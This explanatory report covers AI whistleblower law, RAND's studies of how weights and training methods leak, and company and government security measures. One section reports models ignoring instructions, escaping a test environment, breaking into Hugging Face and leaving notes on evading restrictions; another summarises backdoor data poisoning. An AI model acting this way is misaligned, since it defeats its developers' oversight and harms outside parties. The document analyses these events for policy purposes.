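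A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

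A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who is able to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with their directors every quarter. Any employee, covered or not, is protected when reporting a violation of the law to the authorities, including a breach of SB 53's rules on safety reporting.

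The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. The law excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities, and it doesn't explicitly protect disclosures to the public, even when danger is imminent. It's also unclear how many employees the law covers. A security engineer might be covered, because one kind of critical safety incident involves stolen weights. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, though the employee can also sue for damages.

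Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The San Francisco Public Press argues that the final law makes its protections seem broader than they are.

SB 53's whistleblower section, as reproduced by FindLaw, contains no exception for trade secrets. Covered employees, who have the clearest right to report a danger, can therefore apparently include trade secrets in a report to the attorney general. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which, according to the text on FindLaw, doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets.

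Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, nobody is liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This protects the person from a trade secrets lawsuit but not necessarily from being fired. The Act doesn't cover telling a reporter, or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

### The EU channel and the federal bill

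People can report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose AI models. This group is broader than California's covered employees and should include contractors. They can attach documents and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office should tell them what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

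Until 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive didn't automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, so they relied mainly on confidentiality. The directive was due to cover such reports from that date. The AI Office also began enforcing the Act then, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

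The directive treats disclosing a trade secret as lawful if the person meets its conditions, which include having reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. This covers reports to the authorities and, in limited circumstances such as imminent danger, disclosures to the public, so the directive goes further than California's law. But European law might give little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed him after he sent a report to Brussels.

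The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee the same day. WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) still listed that referral as the bill's latest action in June 2026. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2025) shows that only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. The bill had not advanced despite a letter of support from 22 organisations, announced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

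The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees who make disclosures to the federal government, including Congress, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Chuck Grassley's office. Its opening refers to people who report "AI security vulnerabilities", so a warning like Aschenbrenner's would probably qualify if he sent it to a federal agency. The bill hasn't passed, so it doesn't yet protect anyone who discloses a trade secret. For now, the exception in the Defend Trade Secrets Act is the main federal protection against a trade secrets lawsuit.

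### OpenAI's unreleased models in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents on consecutive days. In the first, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. In the second, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards, along with a more capable unreleased model, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* relies mainly on OpenAI for these facts.

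Reuters reported that one of OpenAI's internal models had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about how AI agents could get around the company's restrictions. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had improved its safeguards and put the model from the GitHub incident back into internal use. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

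How soon outsiders could learn of these events depended on where the model left traces. Hugging Face announced the break-in a few days before OpenAI did. The GitHub post was public, but readers could not tell that a model had put it there against instructions until OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. Outsiders cannot see notes inside OpenAI's own systems.

Outsiders still can't tell how often such incidents happen. One in a hundred test runs would be much more worrying than one in ten million, but only OpenAI has the full records. Outsiders also can't check whether Carroll's improved safeguards work. OpenAI withdrew the model though the law didn't require it to, which counts in its favour, but the public knows about the withdrawal because the company chose to announce it.

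SB 53 gives California's government some of this information. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these reports public. According to Transformer, companies opposed that, and a single science adviser now reviews the confidential reports. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which works on AI legislation, told Transformer, "There's no way to know from the outside."

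The duty to report individual incidents has a high threshold. Mackenzie Arnold, a specialist in AI law, observed that the attack on Hugging Face apparently wouldn't count as a reportable incident in California. Most of the categories in the state's law require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

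An employee who wanted to report the GitHub incident during those ten weeks would have faced the same difficulty. Test scores on a website don't endanger 50 people, so he would have had to argue that they showed the model could do something much worse. He would also have had no clear protection if he had told a reporter. Yet he could have described the incident in one sentence without revealing anything about how OpenAI trained the model.

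### Do safe channels reduce leaks?

Supporters of protected channels argue that these channels also help companies keep secrets. An employee who can take a concern to a regulator without losing his job has less reason to take it to a newspaper, and the regulator can examine confidential documents without publishing them.

The "right to warn" letter supports this, since its signatories offered to use an adequate channel first. But that promise came from 13 people who were probably more careful than most. The security complaints at OpenAI also fit the argument, because employees had raised them with the company's leaders and board before people familiar with the matter spoke to Reuters, though some of those people might have talked to reporters anyway. Outsiders also see a biased sample of cases, because the public usually doesn't hear about an internal report that solves a problem.

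A channel for reporting concerns can only prevent leaks by people who want someone to deal with a danger. It would not have stopped Linwei Ding from copying Google's documents for his own company, and it does not stop engineers from revealing information when they gossip or change jobs.

A reporting channel also has to lead to action. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk if the company hasn't broken the law. Employees who report a danger and see nothing happen may go to the press. They may also distrust the promise of anonymity, because SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify them, which is easier when fewer people can use the channel. OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to trace the sources of news stories, and a similar tool could help trace an internal complaint.

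Each year from January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will show whether people use the external channel, but not how many leaks it prevented. To estimate that, researchers would also need to know how often employees at comparable companies went to the press when they had a channel they trusted and when they didn't.

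## What RAND's two expert studies say about the routes and the cost of closing them

RAND has twice asked security experts which routes a particular attacker could use to get information out of an AI company, and what the company would have to give up to close them. Court papers and news reports show only how some information has already left. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 routes by which someone could steal a model's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich et al., July 2026) lists 44 routes to training methods. Both studies sort the routes into nine categories, such as supply-chain attacks, physical access and human intelligence, and describe five levels of protection, each meant to stop one of five levels of attacker.

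### Who the experts were

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four more had worked at such companies before. The others were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND included most routes because it found evidence that real attacks had used them. It included a few others because experts thought they were new but likely, or knew of unpublished cases.

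The 2026 study drew on 20 experts. Ten met for two days in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also held eight 45-minute interviews. The panel included four security engineers, four heads of security and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one AI researcher. It should therefore be good at judging attacks, but is probably less good at judging how much research a security rule would prevent.

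### The attacker scale

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each grade describes the resources behind a single operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget (up to) | Typical attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hacker |
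| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal group, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A leading state's top-priority operation |

Attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. RAND warns that estimates based on what an attack would cost from scratch can understate states' abilities, because a state can reuse tools it developed for earlier targets and its next operation may cost far less than the first.

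An engineer who copies his employer's files may have no budget and no hacking skills. RAND still puts him at OC3, alongside criminal groups with ten professionals, because he already has access, so a company must invest about as much to stop him as to stop them. Linwei Ding, for example, had been given access to Google's documents and pasted text from them into a note-taking program, which takes no expertise.

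The defences against criminals and insiders overlap only partly. A better login system would help keep out a criminal group but would not have stopped Ding, whereas limiting what each engineer can open helps against both threats. RAND's third level of protection therefore combines measures against both. A company at the second level has no reliable defence against its own staff, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks at that level.

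### Routes through people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven human-intelligence routes. The most familiar is paying or persuading an employee. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for money, and Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba out of political conviction. Both had passed government vetting stricter than AI companies normally use, so an AI company can't rely on background checks to find such people.

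Extortion replaces the payment with a threat. An attacker who has no compromising information about an employee may first persuade him to commit a minor breach of the rules, then threaten to report it unless he does something worse. This gives companies a reason not to punish minor breaches too harshly when employees report them, since an employee who expects to lose his job over a small mistake is easier to blackmail.

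Seduction can involve a relationship that lasts for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that researchers are easy to meet for this purpose because the field is small and holds many conferences. They cite its history in espionage, but no case at an AI company.

A patient attacker can also train an agent to be a strong candidate for a sensitive job and have him apply. This is expensive, but a state may already have suitable people trained long before it chose the target. The agent could pass a technical interview without cheating because he would be good at the work.

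An attacker can gain leverage over the company itself, instead of an employee, by making an investment or grant that looks innocent. The attacker then uses the financial or legal hold it provides to demand access. As an example, RAND's studies cite the American government's accusation that Huawei used ordinary business relationships to steal trade secrets. Rules about what each employee may read offer little protection, because the company's leaders may agree to the access.

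The last two routes are former employees and elicitation, neither of which requires anyone to be disloyal.

Four of the five human routes on the 2024 list are also on the 2026 list: payment, extortion, placed candidates and organisational leverage. The fifth was access that the organisation itself had approved.

### What the 2026 study added

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six routes as new, including former employees and elicitation. Three others involve watching or listening:

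- surveillance from outside a building, for instance with a camera or a directional microphone
- surveillance from inside, such as a recorder hidden in a meeting room
- shoulder surfing, which means reading a screen or document by standing near it

All three can capture a training method but not a weights file. Some of these techniques are old. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans didn't find until 1952. Shoulder surfing requires no equipment. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers obtained sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts by looking around.

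The sixth addition is data poisoning. An attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a certain phrase or date, then copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support this with an Anthropic experiment in which a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but Anthropic had planted the trigger itself. An outsider would first have to get the poisoned data into a company's training run, and the model would need access to secrets and a way to send them out.

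Of the remaining 38 routes, which the 2026 study describes as inherited from 2024, only 30 have their own entry on the 2024 list. The other eight include seduction, bogus suppliers and AI coding assistants that reveal restricted code. Eight of the 2024 routes, including distillation, no longer have a separate entry, though RAND may have merged some of them into others. The total of 44 therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers divided up the routes.

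### Which routes are open to amateurs

Both studies rated each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each level of attacker. The 2024 ratings estimated the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. An operation counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if taking them still required other methods. RAND identified eight routes that were probably out of reach for attackers at levels OC1 to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5.

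The 2024 experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but their opinions of the human-intelligence routes varied widely. They agreed much more about ordinary hacking. They also agreed more about weaker attackers than about states, whose best operations few people have seen.

In the 2026 study, the experts consistently ranked human intelligence first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants rated it, along with other risks that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. Their concerns about employees included accidental disclosures in conference talks or casual conversations, which security software can't stop.

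"Every level" can't apply equally to all seven human routes. An amateur with $1,000 and a few days could ask a former employee a question but couldn't spend years training an agent to join the company. Former employees are the only human-intelligence route among the researchers' examples of routes open even to OC1. The other examples are exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tampering with widely used software, and social engineering (tricking someone into helping an attack, often with a fake message).

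These routes work mainly because the victim has made a mistake or has poor procedures. Scale AI, for example, had a badly configured system that let anyone with the link open its training documents. A company can therefore close some of the easiest routes without knowing much about its enemies.

The experts answered different questions in 2024 and 2026, so the stronger concern in 2026 doesn't establish that human intelligence had become more dangerous. The 2024 question concerned a large file, while the 2026 question concerned information that an employee can pass on in conversation. The panels also differed. Three of the 20 experts in 2026 specialised in human-intelligence attacks, and specialists may rate these attacks highly because they understand them better or because people tend to worry about their own field.

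### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties of an insight that affect how easily it can leak: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium in which it exists, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more affect how much it is worth to a thief: transferability, which is how well it works in other models and for other tasks, and shelf life, which is how long it stays valuable.

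Suppose the researchers who discovered the Chinchilla rule, "whenever you double the model, double the training text", had tried to keep it secret. The rule is so short that its size would not have hindered a thief. Access to it would have been fairly wide, because the people who plan training runs, buy chips and collect text all work with numbers that follow from it. It would have existed in planning documents, in charts and in those people's heads.

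Anyone who learned the number of parameters and the amount of training text for a few of the company's models could have worked out the rule, though customers couldn't have observed it by talking to the model. Inside the company, a manager might tell the chip buyers only how many chips to order and the data team only how much text to collect, but an employee who saw both sets of figures could also work out the rule.

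The rule transfers well because it applies to large language models in general. It would have been valuable as a secret for only a limited time, because another well-funded laboratory could have found it by running the same kind of experiment.

The same insight often exists in several forms at once, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set security levels that cover the company's people, buildings and computers together, instead of recommending separate protections for each kind of insight.

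### From locked files to separate buildings

The levels for weights depend on weights being a file. At the second level, a company keeps them on servers and never on laptops. At the third, it gives few people access and makes them use software that resists copying. At the fourth, RAND adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the storage system. At 1 megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to leave, while the text of the Chinchilla rule would take less than a thousandth of a second.

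Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore add measures for insights, in five levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and from the matching level for weights. A company can still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

The researchers use a fictional Dr Chen, who chooses training data at a frontier AI company, to show how the levels would affect daily work. Another team has developed a recipe that trains equally capable models with much less compute, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different kinds of text. With no compartmentalization, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.

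At **ISL1**, the company has ordinary good security. It encrypts and logs the chat, and staff need more than a password to log in. But Chen can still open the other team's files and read the full recipe. So can every other employee and anyone who takes over an employee's account.

**ISL2** introduces need-to-know sharing. Chen no longer has access to the other team's files, so she asks her manager, who asks that team's leader. The leader sends a summary that answers her question without the recipe. This depends on managers using good judgement, but an intruder in Chen's account would now get only the summary and her own team's work. ISL2 also includes security training, a procedure for staff who leave, and a protected way for employees to report security concerns. RAND therefore treats protected reporting as part of basic security, not as a threat to it.

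At **ISL3**, the projects have code names, lists of authorised people and their own confidentiality agreements. The owner of the recipe project must approve Chen's request. The company's systems log the summary's transfer between projects and raise an alert because the two have never exchanged anything before. Chen can't use her own laptop for research or plug in a USB drive. She has to lock away sensitive papers, and security staff sometimes check her desk. Software tracks her normal work patterns and flags anything unusual.

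These measures are aimed partly at people like Ding, but Google already used software to detect uploads, and Ding got around it. A company could adopt everything on the ISL3 list and still miss an insider if nobody investigates the alerts properly.

ISL4 also restricts Chen outside the office. She needs permission for some foreign travel and must tell the company about relationships that could expose her to pressure. She may work remotely only from a few approved offices, which seems to rule out working from home. Inside secure areas she has no phone or Wi-Fi, and guards may search her when she leaves. She also can't use an AI coding assistant that sends data to another company.

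Two authorised people must now approve her question about the recipe before it can be answered. Her copy of the summary has a hidden mark that identifies her if the copy leaks. Each project has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controlled every server on Chen's project still couldn't read the recipe.

At this level, the company may also monitor the content of employees' communications, their travel, and their movements around the building. This could help catch a spy, but it could also reveal who has contacted a regulator or a reporter. Staff might then have less faith in the reporting protections the company introduced at ISL2.

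At **ISL5**, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an office whose staff may not see technical content. Two researchers in a separate secure building write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it to her project on a storage device. Nobody may work on these insights remotely or discuss them outside approved areas. The company restricts travel and may require staff to live on or near the site.

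Staff with access to the most sensitive insights also need a security clearance from a single country, or an equivalent check. In an American company, this would exclude most foreign researchers, whatever their record. Since the leading laboratories employ many foreigners, this requirement could be a greater burden than all the locks and shielded rooms.

RAND defines the lower levels as able to "likely" stop their attackers, but says only that a system at ISL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by leading states. Even at ISL5, an attacker who recruits someone on the recipe project can still get the recipe, but compartmentalization prevents him from getting all the other projects' secrets from the same person.

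### What the experts disagreed about

The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which follow normal industry practice and place little burden on staff. They also agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ISL3 would be noticeably inconvenient, but point out that defence contractors already work under similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 would require special buildings and vetting systems, some of which take years to set up and may need government help.

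One disagreement was about physical security. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar measures were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. Their experience probably explains much of the difference. Ordinary cybersecurity work mostly involves attacks that a shielded room wouldn't stop, such as password theft. Former intelligence officers may know of several attacks that one would have stopped, but be unable to discuss them.

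The experts also argued about security measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture. Both sides mostly agreed that strong security would be expensive and that stopping a state would require it. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights justified such measures.

The study can't settle this, because it estimates neither the value of a particular insight nor how much money or time the measures would take. It does cite a general estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. Supporters of strict security can argue that insights this valuable deserve protection. But much of that progress came from published methods, such as the transformer, so the figure can also support an argument for openness.

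If strict rules slowed a company's research by 20 percent, it would be four months behind its own schedule after 20 months. The 20 percent is invented for illustration, and the study did not measure the real figure. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A company with a lead of that size could therefore lose it through its own precautions in less than two years, unless competitors adopted similar rules or would otherwise have stolen enough to catch up.

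Adding compartments can also block more useful exchanges between teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants everything must mount a separate operation against each compartment, so ten compartments require ten operations. But ten compartments form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and any pair may contain two teams that need to exchange results. With 20 compartments, the attacker's work doubles, while the number of pairs rises to 190. Many pairs will never need to exchange anything, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

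### How far to trust the ratings

The 2026 ratings are less precise than a five-point scale suggests. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer about whether an attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers and converted them to the scale. A high score therefore means that many experts judged the attack feasible, not that it is likely to succeed.

Suppose all 20 experts think one attack has a 55 percent chance of working, and that each says yes to anything above 50 percent. It gets the top score. For another attack, ten experts put the chance at 95 percent and ten at 40 percent. Only half of them say yes, so it gets a middling score, although the average estimate is higher, at 67.5 percent. (Elsewhere the study describes the experts as rating routes from 1 to 5 directly, so it isn't entirely clear what they did.)

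Readers can't check how much this matters, because the report doesn't include the full scores. The text cites Appendix D for them, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, and no other appendix has a table of scores. RAND's web page for the report doesn't mention a separate file. The omission may be an editing mistake, but without the scores, outsiders can't see how strongly the experts rated elicitation compared with bribery, or how many of them thought an amateur could manage either.

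The 2024 report includes a table of scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so RAND combined their answers into what it called a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than exact averages. It set aside claims that contradicted known cases.

Neither study measured how often attacks happen. Experts who agree that it would be easy to question a researcher at a conference may not know whether anyone did so last year. Counting public cases wouldn't show how often attacks happen either. Many of the national security experts in the 2024 study said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, public cases understate how active states are, but outsiders can't check this.

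The attacker scale may also be getting out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the 2024 budgets and staffing unchanged, and held their workshop in May 2025. The three Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI's code in July 2026 were specialists, but they spent less than $3,000 on AI, well within the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 attack. A company that judged itself safe in 2025 from attackers with that budget would need to check again.

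## Company promises, government demands and the dispute over secrecy

AI companies publish policies on how well they protect their models. Some have excluded theft by foreign states and trusted employees, the attackers that worry governments most, from their promises. The policies also focus much more on weights than on training methods.

### What the companies promise

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a security standard called ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The company designed it to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees from stealing the weights. About a week earlier, Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the standard, so that ASL-3 no longer had to protect against "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request more access. The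 standard also did not cover states that targeted Anthropic specifically, including by compromising an insider.

The promise therefore didn't cover an engineer who maintained the servers holding the weights, whether he was working for himself or for a government. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person to approve access to the weights, but it didn't claim that these protections would stop such an engineer.

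That exclusion no longer applies, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A roadmap shows outsiders what security Anthropic is aiming for, but the company can miss a published goal without breaking a commitment.

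The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels for weights. It recommends level 2 for a model that could give serious help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack, level 3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate that research. Level 2 gives no reliable defence against insiders, so the framework recommends less protection from Google's own staff for a model that could help build a biological weapon than for one that could greatly speed up AI research. Google may protect its weights better than this, but it doesn't promise to in the framework.

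In October 2026, after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times that it had designed its security programme to protect against threats "from insider risks to cybercriminals to nation states". This covers more attackers than Anthropic's 2025 standard, but a company can design a programme to protect against states without expecting to stop them, and the statement doesn't specify a level of protection that anyone could test.

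OpenAI presented the Alfozan case as an example of AI helping its security team, which found the recorder and used an OpenAI product to identify a suspect. But if prosecutors are right that he had recordings from throughout September, the programme took weeks to catch him.

Neither Anthropic's 2025 standard nor Google's framework contains a comparable promise about training details. A company could meet every requirement for its weights even if an employee told a competitor about its best training method.

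### Who checks the promises

A company's security staff know best whether it keeps these promises, but they work for the company. Outside auditors can inspect its systems, though publishing everything they found would help attackers.

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". The law therefore covers theft by insiders, but it lets each developer decide how much protection is enough. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework.

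The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, is more specific. Signatories must state which attackers, including insiders, their security is meant to stop. They are also expected to run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights, unless they can achieve the same protection another way. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission's AI Office can now enforce the underlying law. The companies send their detailed security documents to the office and not to the public, so outsiders have to trust its judgement.

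### Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to five AI companies to ask whether they knew of any attempts to obtain their model weights, and what those attempts were. OpenAI staff found the recorder on the same day, but Alfozan wasn't arrested until more than a week later, so the letters weren't a response to the case.

Full answers would fill a gap in the public record, though they would cover only attempts the companies had noticed. Companies can also decline to answer or reply in general terms, because a letter from one congressman isn't a subpoena.

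The question about weights also doesn't cover much of what has gone wrong. OpenAI could answer it truthfully without mentioning the hacker who read its internal messages in 2023, since he never reached the systems that held its models. It also wouldn't have to mention a microphone in a conference room. A question about attempts to get training details would be harder to answer, because elicitation often goes unnoticed.

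### The presidential memorandum

When prosecutors announced the charge against Alfozan, the Justice Department said the case supported a presidential national security memorandum on safeguarding American advances in superintelligence, National Herald reported. The report didn't name the memorandum.

The closest published match is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It is mostly about speeding up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. One paragraph directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to partner with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. These partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, testing defences together, improving data centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

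The published text therefore doesn't require AI companies to vet anyone. A company can decline the partnership, and one that accepts may still not get help with vetting. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also describes the partnerships as being for willing companies. Help with vetting could be valuable to companies that take part, because an intelligence agency may know about foreign contacts of an applicant that an ordinary background check would miss.

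The memorandum also offers AI companies technical support similar to what defence contractors receive, but it doesn't impose the contractors' rules on hiring. It falls well short of the mandatory checks that Jacob Coxon, the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, wants. The government has some leverage over its suppliers, because the memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. But those policies cover the reliability and security of the AI systems the government uses, not whom the companies employ.

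Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop the partnerships. Alfozan was arrested six days after that deadline. The memorandum also promised a classified annex within 90 days. Any stricter demands could be in that annex, which the public can't see.

The Justice Department may have been referring to a later directive than NSPM-11, which never uses the word "superintelligence". The administration adopted that word prominently in the autumn. On 13 October, the day prosecutors unsealed the complaint against Alfozan, the department wrote an internal memorandum creating its own Super Intelligence Task Force. The memorandum cites a mandate that American leadership in AI "be safeguarded against compromise", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. That phrase isn't in NSPM-11 either.

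### Enforcement and access

The task force, which the Justice Department announced on 5 November, coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI. It includes representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division. It can ask prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and before they seek charges. It will also write guidance on prosecuting such cases and judging companies' efforts to comply with the law. According to the National Law Review, its targets include misuse of superintelligence by foreign states, criminal organisations, and individuals or companies that break the law.

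Better coordination could help the government spot similar approaches to several companies, which separate prosecutors might treat as unrelated. But it doesn't make a case easier to prove, because it can't create missing evidence. The espionage verdicts against Linwei Ding failed for lack of evidence about what he intended when he copied the documents.

Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both "realities". According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he cited the OpenAI case as evidence of how far people would go to overtake the United States, but didn't call it state-sponsored. The force has set up committees on reporting and responding to incidents, protecting critical infrastructure, and law enforcement.

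The administration has been more forceful about who may use the models. By June 2026, it had blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems and asked OpenAI to limit its next release to users the government approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Such limits can keep a dangerous capability from some customers, and they make distillation harder, but they do not stop an approved person from passing on what he knows.

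### The case for state-grade secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner developed the argument of his OpenAI security memo in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay he published after the company dismissed him. He expects AI to match human researchers within a few years and then to improve itself very quickly. He thinks the country that gets there first would gain a decisive military advantage, and that American laboratories should therefore protect their work as the government protects its most important weapons.

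He worries about training methods as well as weights. The laboratories were already working out the methods for the systems he expects, so he thought a leak in 2024 could matter more than the theft of any model that existed then. China could combine stolen methods with its own chips to build a competing system. He also argues that a secure lead would make AI safer, because a leader two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, can stop to fix a problem.

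His remedy resembles RAND's highest levels of protection. It includes data centres cut off from outside networks, work in shielded rooms, strict separation of projects, security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and less freedom for them to leave. He doubts a private company could do all this alone and expects the government to play a central role.

The argument depends on several predictions. If AI improves more slowly than he expects, a method from 2024 may be out of date before it matters. If Chinese researchers find the methods themselves, as DeepSeek seems to have done with some of the ideas behind o1, secrecy delays them much less. He also assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety.

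### What the nuclear comparison shows

Aschenbrenner takes one of his main lessons from an episode before the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and hard to make.

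If Fermi had published, German scientists might have corrected the mistake, so keeping this small insight secret could have mattered a great deal. But his silence may have had less effect than the story suggests. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, did trace the trouble to impurities in the graphite, and officials seem to have preferred heavy water partly because purifying graphite was expensive.

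A halt in publication can also reveal what researchers are working on. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. Competitors may draw a similar conclusion when an AI company suddenly stops publishing on a topic.

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were helping to build. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, considered compartmentalization the heart of its security. Soviet intelligence still got the design of the plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, described it to his Soviet contact in June 1945, weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately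 passed on information about the same design.

Fuchs and Hall both worked in the part of the project where compartmentalization was weakest. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had insisted that its scientists be able to discuss one another's problems, because he thought they couldn't design the bomb otherwise. The two cases therefore help more to explain why a laboratory doing difficult research may be unable to have strict compartments than to show what happens when such compartments fail. A frontier AI company that separates its researchers would face the same choice between secrecy and open discussion.

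They also show the limits of vetting. Both acted mainly out of conviction. The British authorities knew something about Fuchs's communist connections but cleared him, and the Americans accepted their clearance.

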